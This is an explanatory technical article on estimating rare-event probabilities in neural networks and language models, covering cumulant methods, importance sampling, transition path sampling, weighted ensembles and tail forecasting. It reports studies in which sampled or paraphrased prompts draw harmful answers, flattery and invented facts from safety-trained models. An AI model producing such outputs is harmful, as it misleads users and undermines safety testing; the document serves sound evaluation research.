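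The algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Higher-order cumulants are all zero for a Gaussian distribution, so they measure departures from one. In a wide random network, each unit's input is a sum of many weakly related terms, so it is nearly Gaussian and its higher cumulants are small.

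Multiplying by a weight matrix changes the cumulants in a simple way. If Z = WX and κ denotes a cumulant, then

κ[Zᵢ, Zⱼ] = Σ over k, l of Wᵢₖ Wⱼₗ κ[Xₖ, Xₗ],

and a cumulant of order r uses r copies of W in the same way.

The nonlinear step is harder. Suppose a unit applies a function φ, such as a ReLU, to an input with mean μ and variance σ². The algorithm writes φ as a Hermite expansion,

φ(z) = Σₖ (cₖ/k!) · σᵏ · Heₖ((z − μ)/σ),

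where the Hermite polynomials begin He₀(x) = 1, He₁(x) = x and He₂(x) = x² − 1. The coefficient is cₖ = E[φ(Y) Heₖ((Y − μ)/σ)]/σᵏ for a Gaussian Y with the same mean and variance. When the inputs Zᵢ and Zⱼ are jointly Gaussian, the covariance after the nonlinear step is

Cov[φ(Zᵢ), φ(Zⱼ)] = Σ over k ≥ 1 of (cₖ⁽ⁱ⁾ cₖ⁽ʲ⁾/k!) · Cov[Zᵢ, Zⱼ]ᵏ.

A more general formula adds the effects of higher cumulants.

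For two ReLU units with standard Gaussian inputs of correlation r, this series begins r/4 + r²/(4π). At a width of 256, r is typically around 1/16, so the second term is about 2% of the first. But a unit's own variance corresponds to r = 1, where the first term gives 0.25 instead of the correct 0.341. That error would not shrink in wider networks, so the algorithm calculates variances separately from an expansion of φ². Without this and a related adjustment, the mean squared error in Wu and colleagues' experiments did not fall as width increased.

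### Accuracy at equal compute

Tracking cumulants up to order K gives a mean squared error proportional to 1/nᴷ. When K is at least 3, a compressed representation reduces the running time from order nᴷ⁺¹ to nᴷ. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time of order n/ε², whereas Monte Carlo needs time of order n²/ε². The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers and ε² of order 1/n² or smaller. The result concerns the average error over random networks, so it doesn't provide an error bar for a particular network.

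In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, at equal compute, the compressed versions had about a thousandth of Monte Carlo's mean squared error with two hidden layers and a tenth to a hundredth with four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than Monte Carlo at K = 4. Compute was measured in arithmetic operations. The advantage in running time was generally smaller because the researchers had not optimised parts of their code.

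For rare events, they replaced the last ReLU layer of networks with four hidden layers with a threshold at 3 and used K = 3. The method used as much computation as 5,695 Monte Carlo samples. Its relative error was below 30% for probabilities of about 1.8×10⁻⁶, a hundred times smaller than 1/5,695. Crude Monte Carlo would need over six million samples to do as well. The method outperformed the alternatives for probabilities down to about 2×10⁻⁸. Below that, no method was much better than always estimating zero.

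The alternatives were crude Monte Carlo, a constant estimate of zero, and two methods that extrapolated from sampled means, variances and third cumulants. The comparison did not include importance sampling or splitting, which would be harder to beat for networks with Gaussian inputs and known weights.

### From random to trained networks

The central difficulty is that trained weights are not random. The two-ReLU network g(x) = |x₁| shows how an estimate can fail when weights have a definite structure. Its output has mean 0.798 and variance 0.363. A Gaussian with this mean and variance exceeds 4 with probability 5.4×10⁻⁸, less than a thousandth of the correct 6.33×10⁻⁵. Adding the Hermite term for the third cumulant raises the estimate to 1.4×10⁻⁶, still 45 times too low. The output is far from Gaussian, so its tail depends on cumulants that the calculation leaves out.

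The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes the same obstacle for trained networks, where particular high-order departures from a Gaussian can become important. The Center's researchers suspect that the algorithm would need extra information about which departures to track, updated at each training step, but they have not yet produced such an algorithm. Wu and colleagues did use their estimates to train a width-8 network to imitate a random width-16 one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the weights stop being random as training proceeds.

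Making these estimates for trained networks appears to remain an unsolved problem. AIcrowd, which runs a contest with the Alignment Research Center to improve the estimators, calls developing methods for trained networks the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard". The contest uses random networks. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep and accepted entries until 17 October 2026. A language model would add another problem, because real prompts come from a distribution that nobody can write down. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* lists a way to handle such distributions among the things its programme still needs.

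## Random text from a language model given a fixed prompt

Wu and Hilton's benchmark makes the prompt random and has the model always output its most likely token. Chat models usually sample each token instead, so one prompt can lead to a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. Fix the prompt and let Y be the sampled output, a sequence of T tokens. The model computes the probability of each token given the earlier ones, so the probability of a whole output is a product:

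f(y) = Π over t of f(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

A judge h, often another model, assigns h(y) = 1 to harmful outputs and 0 to the rest. The goal is to estimate p = P(h(Y) = 1). An agent's output may be a series of actions, which the model also writes as tokens.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much testing can miss when it checks only one answer per request. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely answer, a judge flagged 1.6% of the requests. When the model gave 10,000 sampled answers per request, the judge flagged at least one answer for 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

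### Weights that multiply token by token

For a proposal q that generates text, the likelihood ratio is also a product:

L(y) = Π over t of f(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / q(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Only output tokens contribute factors, so a long prompt does not make the weights less stable in itself.

Suppose the model chooses between two tokens with equal probability at each position, while the proposal chooses them with probabilities 0.55 and 0.45. The average squared weight per token is 0.5²/0.55 + 0.5²/0.45 = 1.0101. If these choices are independent of the event, they multiply the estimator's second moment by 1.0101^T over T tokens. The table compares this with a proposal that uses 0.6 and 0.4.

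| Output length in tokens | Factor for 0.55 and 0.45 | Factor for 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 59 |
| 500 | 152 | 730 million |

The average weight is always 1, but a typical 500-token output from the second proposal has a weight of about 1/24,000, so most estimates would be far too low. High-dimensional inputs cause the same weight degeneracy.

In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) separate this problem from a lack of hits. If a fraction r of the proposal's outputs are hits, and v is the relative variance of the weights among those hits, then one draw has relative variance

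(1 − r)/r + v/r.

With r = ½ and equal weights, 100 draws give a 10% standard error. Reaching the same standard error takes 20,100 draws with the same r but v = 100, which could happen if the proposal favours a few ways of producing the event.

### Four methods from 2026

Four methods published in 2026 try to control or avoid these weights. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, run a Markov chain over whole outputs. Angell and colleagues sample from a second model, and Yang and colleagues train a proposal by changing the original model's parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but reallocate effort among unfinished outputs.

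| Method | What it needs | Reference values | Reported gain over crude Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dorman and colleagues | Completions and a score that varies smoothly | 4.2 million crude samples, none in the far tail | Reaches densities orders of magnitude lower with equal tokens |
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights, example outputs and a judge | 10,000 crude samples per request | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
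| Yang and colleagues | Model weights, gradients and a differentiable score | Probabilities down to 1.1×10⁻⁹, with about 1% standard error for the rarest words | Over 800 times less computation for words with p between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ |
| Liu and colleagues | Completions and a score, preferably also internal activations | 10,000 to about a million crude samples | About 2 times fewer samples in the main test |

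The gains are not directly comparable, because the methods were tested on different events and the reference values vary greatly in quality.

### Editing whole outputs

Dorman and colleagues use transition path sampling, a technique from statistical physics. Given a score s(y), the aim is to sample from the tilted distribution

f_λ(y) ∝ f(y) · exp(λs(y)),

where a larger λ favours higher scores. Each step cuts the current output at a random position and lets the model write a new ending. For outputs of fixed length, the chain accepts the new version with probability min(1, exp(λ(s(new) − s(old)))). The model's own probabilities cancel because the model wrote the ending, so the method needs only the text and its score.

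Umbrella sampling then combines the samples from several values of λ. If a share αⱼ of the samples comes from λⱼ, each output receives the weight

1 / Σⱼ αⱼ exp(λⱼs(y))/Zⱼ, with Zⱼ = E[exp(λⱼs(Y))].

The constants Zⱼ are unknown, but each is an average that can be estimated from the same weighted samples. This gives one equation per constant, and a program solves the equations together.

The test model was TinyStories-8M, an eight-million-parameter model that writes children's stories. One score measured how hard a 100-token continuation was to read, and another was the logarithm of its probability. For each score, the method used about 400 million tokens, as many as the crude sample. It produced continuations with readability scores beyond those in the training data, and at those scores the model often repeats itself. One continuation repeated "ru" more than 50 times, yet the model gave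 such text a fairly high probability.

No independent reference exists for those far tails. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by nearly their full value. They conclude that these estimates probably have the right order of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on events with known probabilities, each being that a given token appears in ten tokens of GPT-2 Small output. With 128,000 outputs per event, the method estimated 6.0×10⁻⁴ for an event with a reference probability of 6.2×10⁻⁴, and 7.4×10⁻⁶ for one with a reference probability of 1.15×10⁻⁵. It found no hits for three rarer events, with probabilities of 1.8×10⁻⁶ or less. The settings may explain much of this failure. For the two events the method did find, the biased chains produced hits only 1.7 and 5.8 times as often as ordinary sampling, so a stronger bias might have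 helped. Yang and colleagues also used one schedule for all events and ran each chain for 1,219 steps per bias value, whereas Dorman and colleagues had used 40,000.

### Sampling from a second model

Angell and colleagues use a modified copy of the model that gives harmful answers more often. They make it a better proposal in two ways. First, they switch back to the original model after a fixed number of tokens. Every later factor in the weight is then 1, so the weight of a long answer is no less stable than the weight of its opening.

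The second way to limit the weights is to mix the two models' probabilities at each token. If the original model has a share α of the mixture, each token's factor in the weight is at most 1/α. The weight is the product of these factors, so with α = ½ its cap after 20 mixed tokens is 2²⁰, about a million. This is a much weaker limit than mixing the distributions over whole texts, which would cap the entire weight at 1/α, or 2 in this example.

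A version of the cross-entropy method chooses the strength of the modification, the switching point and α using a tenth of the requests, and the resulting proposal is used for all of them. With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 crude samples. On 20 leading questions for each of two other behaviours, flattering the user and inventing facts, the method was at least as accurate as crude sampling at every sample size, and it helped most where the behaviour was rare.

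The agreement provides little evidence about probabilities below 10⁻⁴, because Angell and colleagues excluded requests for which crude sampling found no harmful answer. If a request's true probability of a harmful answer is 10⁻⁵, a crude sample of 10,000 answers contains no harmful ones about 90% of the time, and the request is excluded. Otherwise, the reference estimate is at least 10⁻⁴, or ten times the true probability.

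They also paraphrased 309 of the requests 25 times each. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B was 1.3×10⁻⁷ with the original wording and 0.28 with the riskiest paraphrase. Crude sampling confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases produce harmful answers quickly. It could not confirm the lowest estimates, which might be too low because the proposal missed some kinds of harmful answer. Even so, paraphrasing often changed the risk by orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one wording may be a poor guide to the risk of another.

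### Searching over the model's weights

The method of Yang and colleagues does not need examples of the event. It changes the model's weights step by step to increase the average of

S(y) − λR(y)

over outputs from the current proposal. The score S rewards progress towards the event. For a target word, it is the average log-probability of that word across all positions. The penalty R adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the proposal's next-token distribution from the original one at every position. The program raises λ when the observed weights become too uneven and lowers it when they are more even than required.

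The divergence is easier to estimate from a training batch than the variance of the weights, because it depends mostly on outputs the proposal produces often. Penalizing the variance would seem more direct, but the variance depends mostly on outputs so rare under the proposal that a batch usually misses them. Neither penalty can recover a part of the event that the score S does not capture.

The tests cover 319 combinations of event, model and output length. The models are GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a Gemma-2 model with 2.6 billion. Most events are the appearance of one particular token. Others require three words, or text that a simple classifier rates as profane.

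For single tokens, the reference values come from ordinary outputs and the formula

Σ over t of f(v | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) · I(v has not appeared before t).

At each position, the model computes the probability of the token v even when it samples another token, so every output contributes to the estimate. With about a million outputs, the relative standard error was 0.74% for an event of probability 4.0×10⁻⁹. Counting how often v appears would take about 10¹¹ outputs to get a relative standard error of even 10% for an event of probability 10⁻⁹.

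Yang and colleagues required 95% of estimates to be within a factor of ten of the reference value. For an event of probability p, crude Monte Carlo needs about 3/p outputs for this, because with fewer, more than 5% of its estimates would be zero. For 50-token outputs and probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷, it needed about 92 million outputs on average, while the trained proposal needed 1,100. Including training, the trained proposal reduced computation by a factor of 949. For ten-token outputs, it needed 349 outputs on GPT-2 and 1,445 on Gemma-2, which suggests that estimation may be harder for larger models.

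For common events, training uses more computation than it saves. When the event was three common words in a given order, with p = 2.6×10⁻³, the method used about 59 times as much computation as crude sampling. The two used equal amounts near p = 3×10⁻⁵. Events that allowed the words in any order were harder for the method, and the largest saving in computation fell from a factor of 35 to 11.

The single-token events can also be estimated with fewer outputs. The reported standard error implies that the reference formula reaches 10% accuracy with about 5,600 ordinary outputs, even at p = 4.0×10⁻⁹, while training one proposal uses 38,400. The trained proposal is useful only for events without such a formula, which include most harmful behaviour. But a score S is much harder to write for harmful behaviour than for a word. In a small test, a proposal trained for one word became less accurate when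 the event allowed other words or required additional ones. Yang and colleagues have in mind agents that delete data or move money, but they did not test any agent's actions.

### Reallocating effort among unfinished outputs

The weighted ensemble method keeps the original model throughout and requires no training. It starts N outputs, each with weight 1/N, and proceeds in stages:

1. Let the model extend every output to the next checkpoint.
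2. Sort the unfinished outputs into bins by how likely they seem to reach the event.
3. Give each occupied bin about the same number of places. Fill them with copies of the outputs in that bin, drawn at random in proportion to their weights.
4. Divide the bin's total weight equally among the copies, and return to step 1 until the outputs are complete.
5. Add up the weights of the outputs that the judge flags.

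Like multilevel splitting, this method makes more copies of the partial texts that seem more likely to lead to the high-risk set. But it doesn't need Markov chain moves to make the copies differ, because the model samples a separate continuation for each. The estimate is unbiased for any choice of bins.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 unfinished stories look ominous, 1% of ominous stories end in the event, and no other stories do. Then p is 10⁻⁴, and 1,000 ordinary runs would produce the event 0.1 times on average. After reallocation, the ominous bin has 500 copies with weight 2×10⁻⁵ each. About five of them reach the event, and their weights add up to about 10⁻⁴.

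But suppose stories in the other bin also reach the event, with probability 10⁻⁴, and so account for half of the true total. Their 500 copies average 0.05 hits per run, each with weight 0.002, so the estimate omits that half in about 95% of runs.

Liu and colleagues derive the variance for large N as σ²/N, where

σ² = U₀ + Σ over checkpoints and bins of (π²/α)(U + V).

For each bin, π is its probability under the original model and α is its share of the copies. V measures how much the chance of reaching the event varies among outputs in the bin, and U measures how much the next stretch of text changes that chance. U₀ is the value of U for the first stretch, before any sorting into bins. The method improves on crude Monte Carlo if σ² is below p(1 − p).

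In the main test, the rare event was a toxic story from a 33-million-parameter story model. The best method for choosing bins clustered the model's internal activations early on and used the judge's score later. Its sample efficiency was up to 2.16 times that of crude sampling, compared with 0.38 times for using the judge's score throughout and 0.18 times for random bins.

Two of the better versions gave estimates within 1% and 4.2% of the reference probability of 1.24×10⁻⁵. This is partly luck, since the reference is based on about 13 hits in a million samples and has a standard error of 28%. A clearer benefit is that the best version gave an estimate of zero in only about 3% of runs, while crude sampling with the same budget of 14,336 outputs would do so 84% of the time.

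Liu and colleagues also ran the method of Angell and colleagues on this problem. Its estimates had a standard deviation of 3.7×10⁻⁵, while the formula for crude sampling gives 2.9×10⁻⁵. The 10- to 20-fold saving therefore did not carry over to this model and event.

The events tested on Llama-3.1-8B were not very rare. For a disinformation request with p = 0.026, the weighted ensemble's estimates averaged 0.022 with a spread of 0.005, which is about the spread crude sampling would give with the same 1,024 outputs. For a request about illegal goods with p = 0.0025, the spread was less than half that of crude sampling, but this comparison is based on only five runs.

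The method's samples also remain useful when the definition of harm changes. In one test, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the reference probability from 4.4×10⁻⁵ to 2.9×10⁻⁴. The reused weighted samples gave estimates between 2.85×10⁻⁴ and 3.30×10⁻⁴. Samples from the second-model method gave 1.2×10⁻⁴, because its proposal had concentrated on the original event.

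### Forecasting the riskiest prompt

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast the highest harm probability among n prompts from users. They measure the harm probability p(x) of each prompt x in a smaller sample of m prompts and extrapolate to n.

The extrapolation uses the score ψ(x) = −log(−log p(x)), which rises with p(x). Extreme value theory implies that, for many distributions, the logarithm of the fraction of prompts above a high score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit this line to the ten highest scores. If Q(n) is the harm probability that one prompt in n exceeds, the line implies

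−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

for constants C and k. For example, suppose Q is 10⁻⁸ at n = 100 and 10⁻⁶ at n = 1,000. The exponent has shrunk from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75, and it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in n. The forecast is 3×10⁻⁵ for 10,000 prompts and 4×10⁻⁴ for 100,000. If the value at n = 1,000 were three times lower, the forecast for 100,000 would be about seven times lower.

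The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution and that the ten highest scores already follow the straight line. The first assumption fails if attackers adapt to the model or people start using it in new ways.

The main experiment used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, for several Claude models and requests about dangerous substances. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, which fits a log-normal distribution to all the scores, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. If the 1.7 average covers the same forecasts as the 72% that were within a factor of ten, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

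In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues saved computation by measuring the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword within it, instead of using a judge. In a smaller test, they sampled answers and counted an answer as harmful if it contained a keyword. Forecasts of whether the highest risk would exceed one half were right 75% of the time. All the forecasts cover at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while a widely used model may receive billions of prompts.

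Angell and colleagues replaced the fixed sentences with their importance sampling estimates. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts with risk at most τ, the chance that at least one of n prompts has a risk above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 paraphrases and predicted the risk in the other 70% well. But the random split put paraphrases of the same request in both groups, so this was an easier test than predicting the risk of new requests.

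### When the judge's errors outnumber the harmful outputs

Every estimate that relies on a judge gives the probability of a flagged output, which may differ greatly from the probability of a harmful one. If the judge flags a fraction s of harmful outputs and a fraction b of harmless ones, the probability of a flag is

s·p + b·(1 − p).

Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and the judge flags 90% of harmful outputs and one harmless output in 10,000. The probability of a flag is then 9×10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁴, or about 1.01×10⁻⁴. This is 101 times p, and fewer than 1% of the flagged outputs are harmful. Better sampling would estimate the flag probability more precisely but would not correct this error. About 99% of the draws from the zero-variance proposal for this judge would be harmless outputs flagged by mistake.

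Subtracting the false positives is hardly practical, because a 1% error in the false positive rate b shifts the corrected estimate by more than p. Measuring b to within 0.1% would take about ten billion outputs already known to be harmless.

Having people check the flagged outputs is more realistic. The analyst keeps the importance weights and counts only the outputs that the reviewers confirm. With the zero-variance proposal for flagged outputs, finding 100 harmful ones would take about 11,000 checks. The estimate would still miss the 10% of harmful outputs that the judge does not flag. A second automatic judge could reduce the reviewers' work, but only to the extent that its mistakes differ from the first judge's.

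False positives could also affect the finding that repeated sampling eventually produces harmful answers to most requests. If the judge's false-positive rate b were 10⁻⁴, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still be flagged at least once in 10,000 answers for 63% of requests. Olmo-3-7B's figure of 17.9% suggests that the rate is lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers. But a uniform rate of only 2×10⁻⁵ would account for all of the 17.9%. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes but do not report a false-positive rate.

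Importance sampling can also hide a judge's mistakes. For one request to the model Phi-4, Angell and colleagues estimate a harm probability of 5×10⁻¹². If the judge wrongly flagged one in a million of that model's ordinary refusals, the probability of a flag would be close to 10⁻⁶. A sample of 1,000 outputs would almost never include one of these wrongly flagged refusals, especially when the proposal favours harmful answers. The estimate would then leave out the false positives, and it could be much closer to the true risk than to the probability of a flag, which it is supposed to measure.
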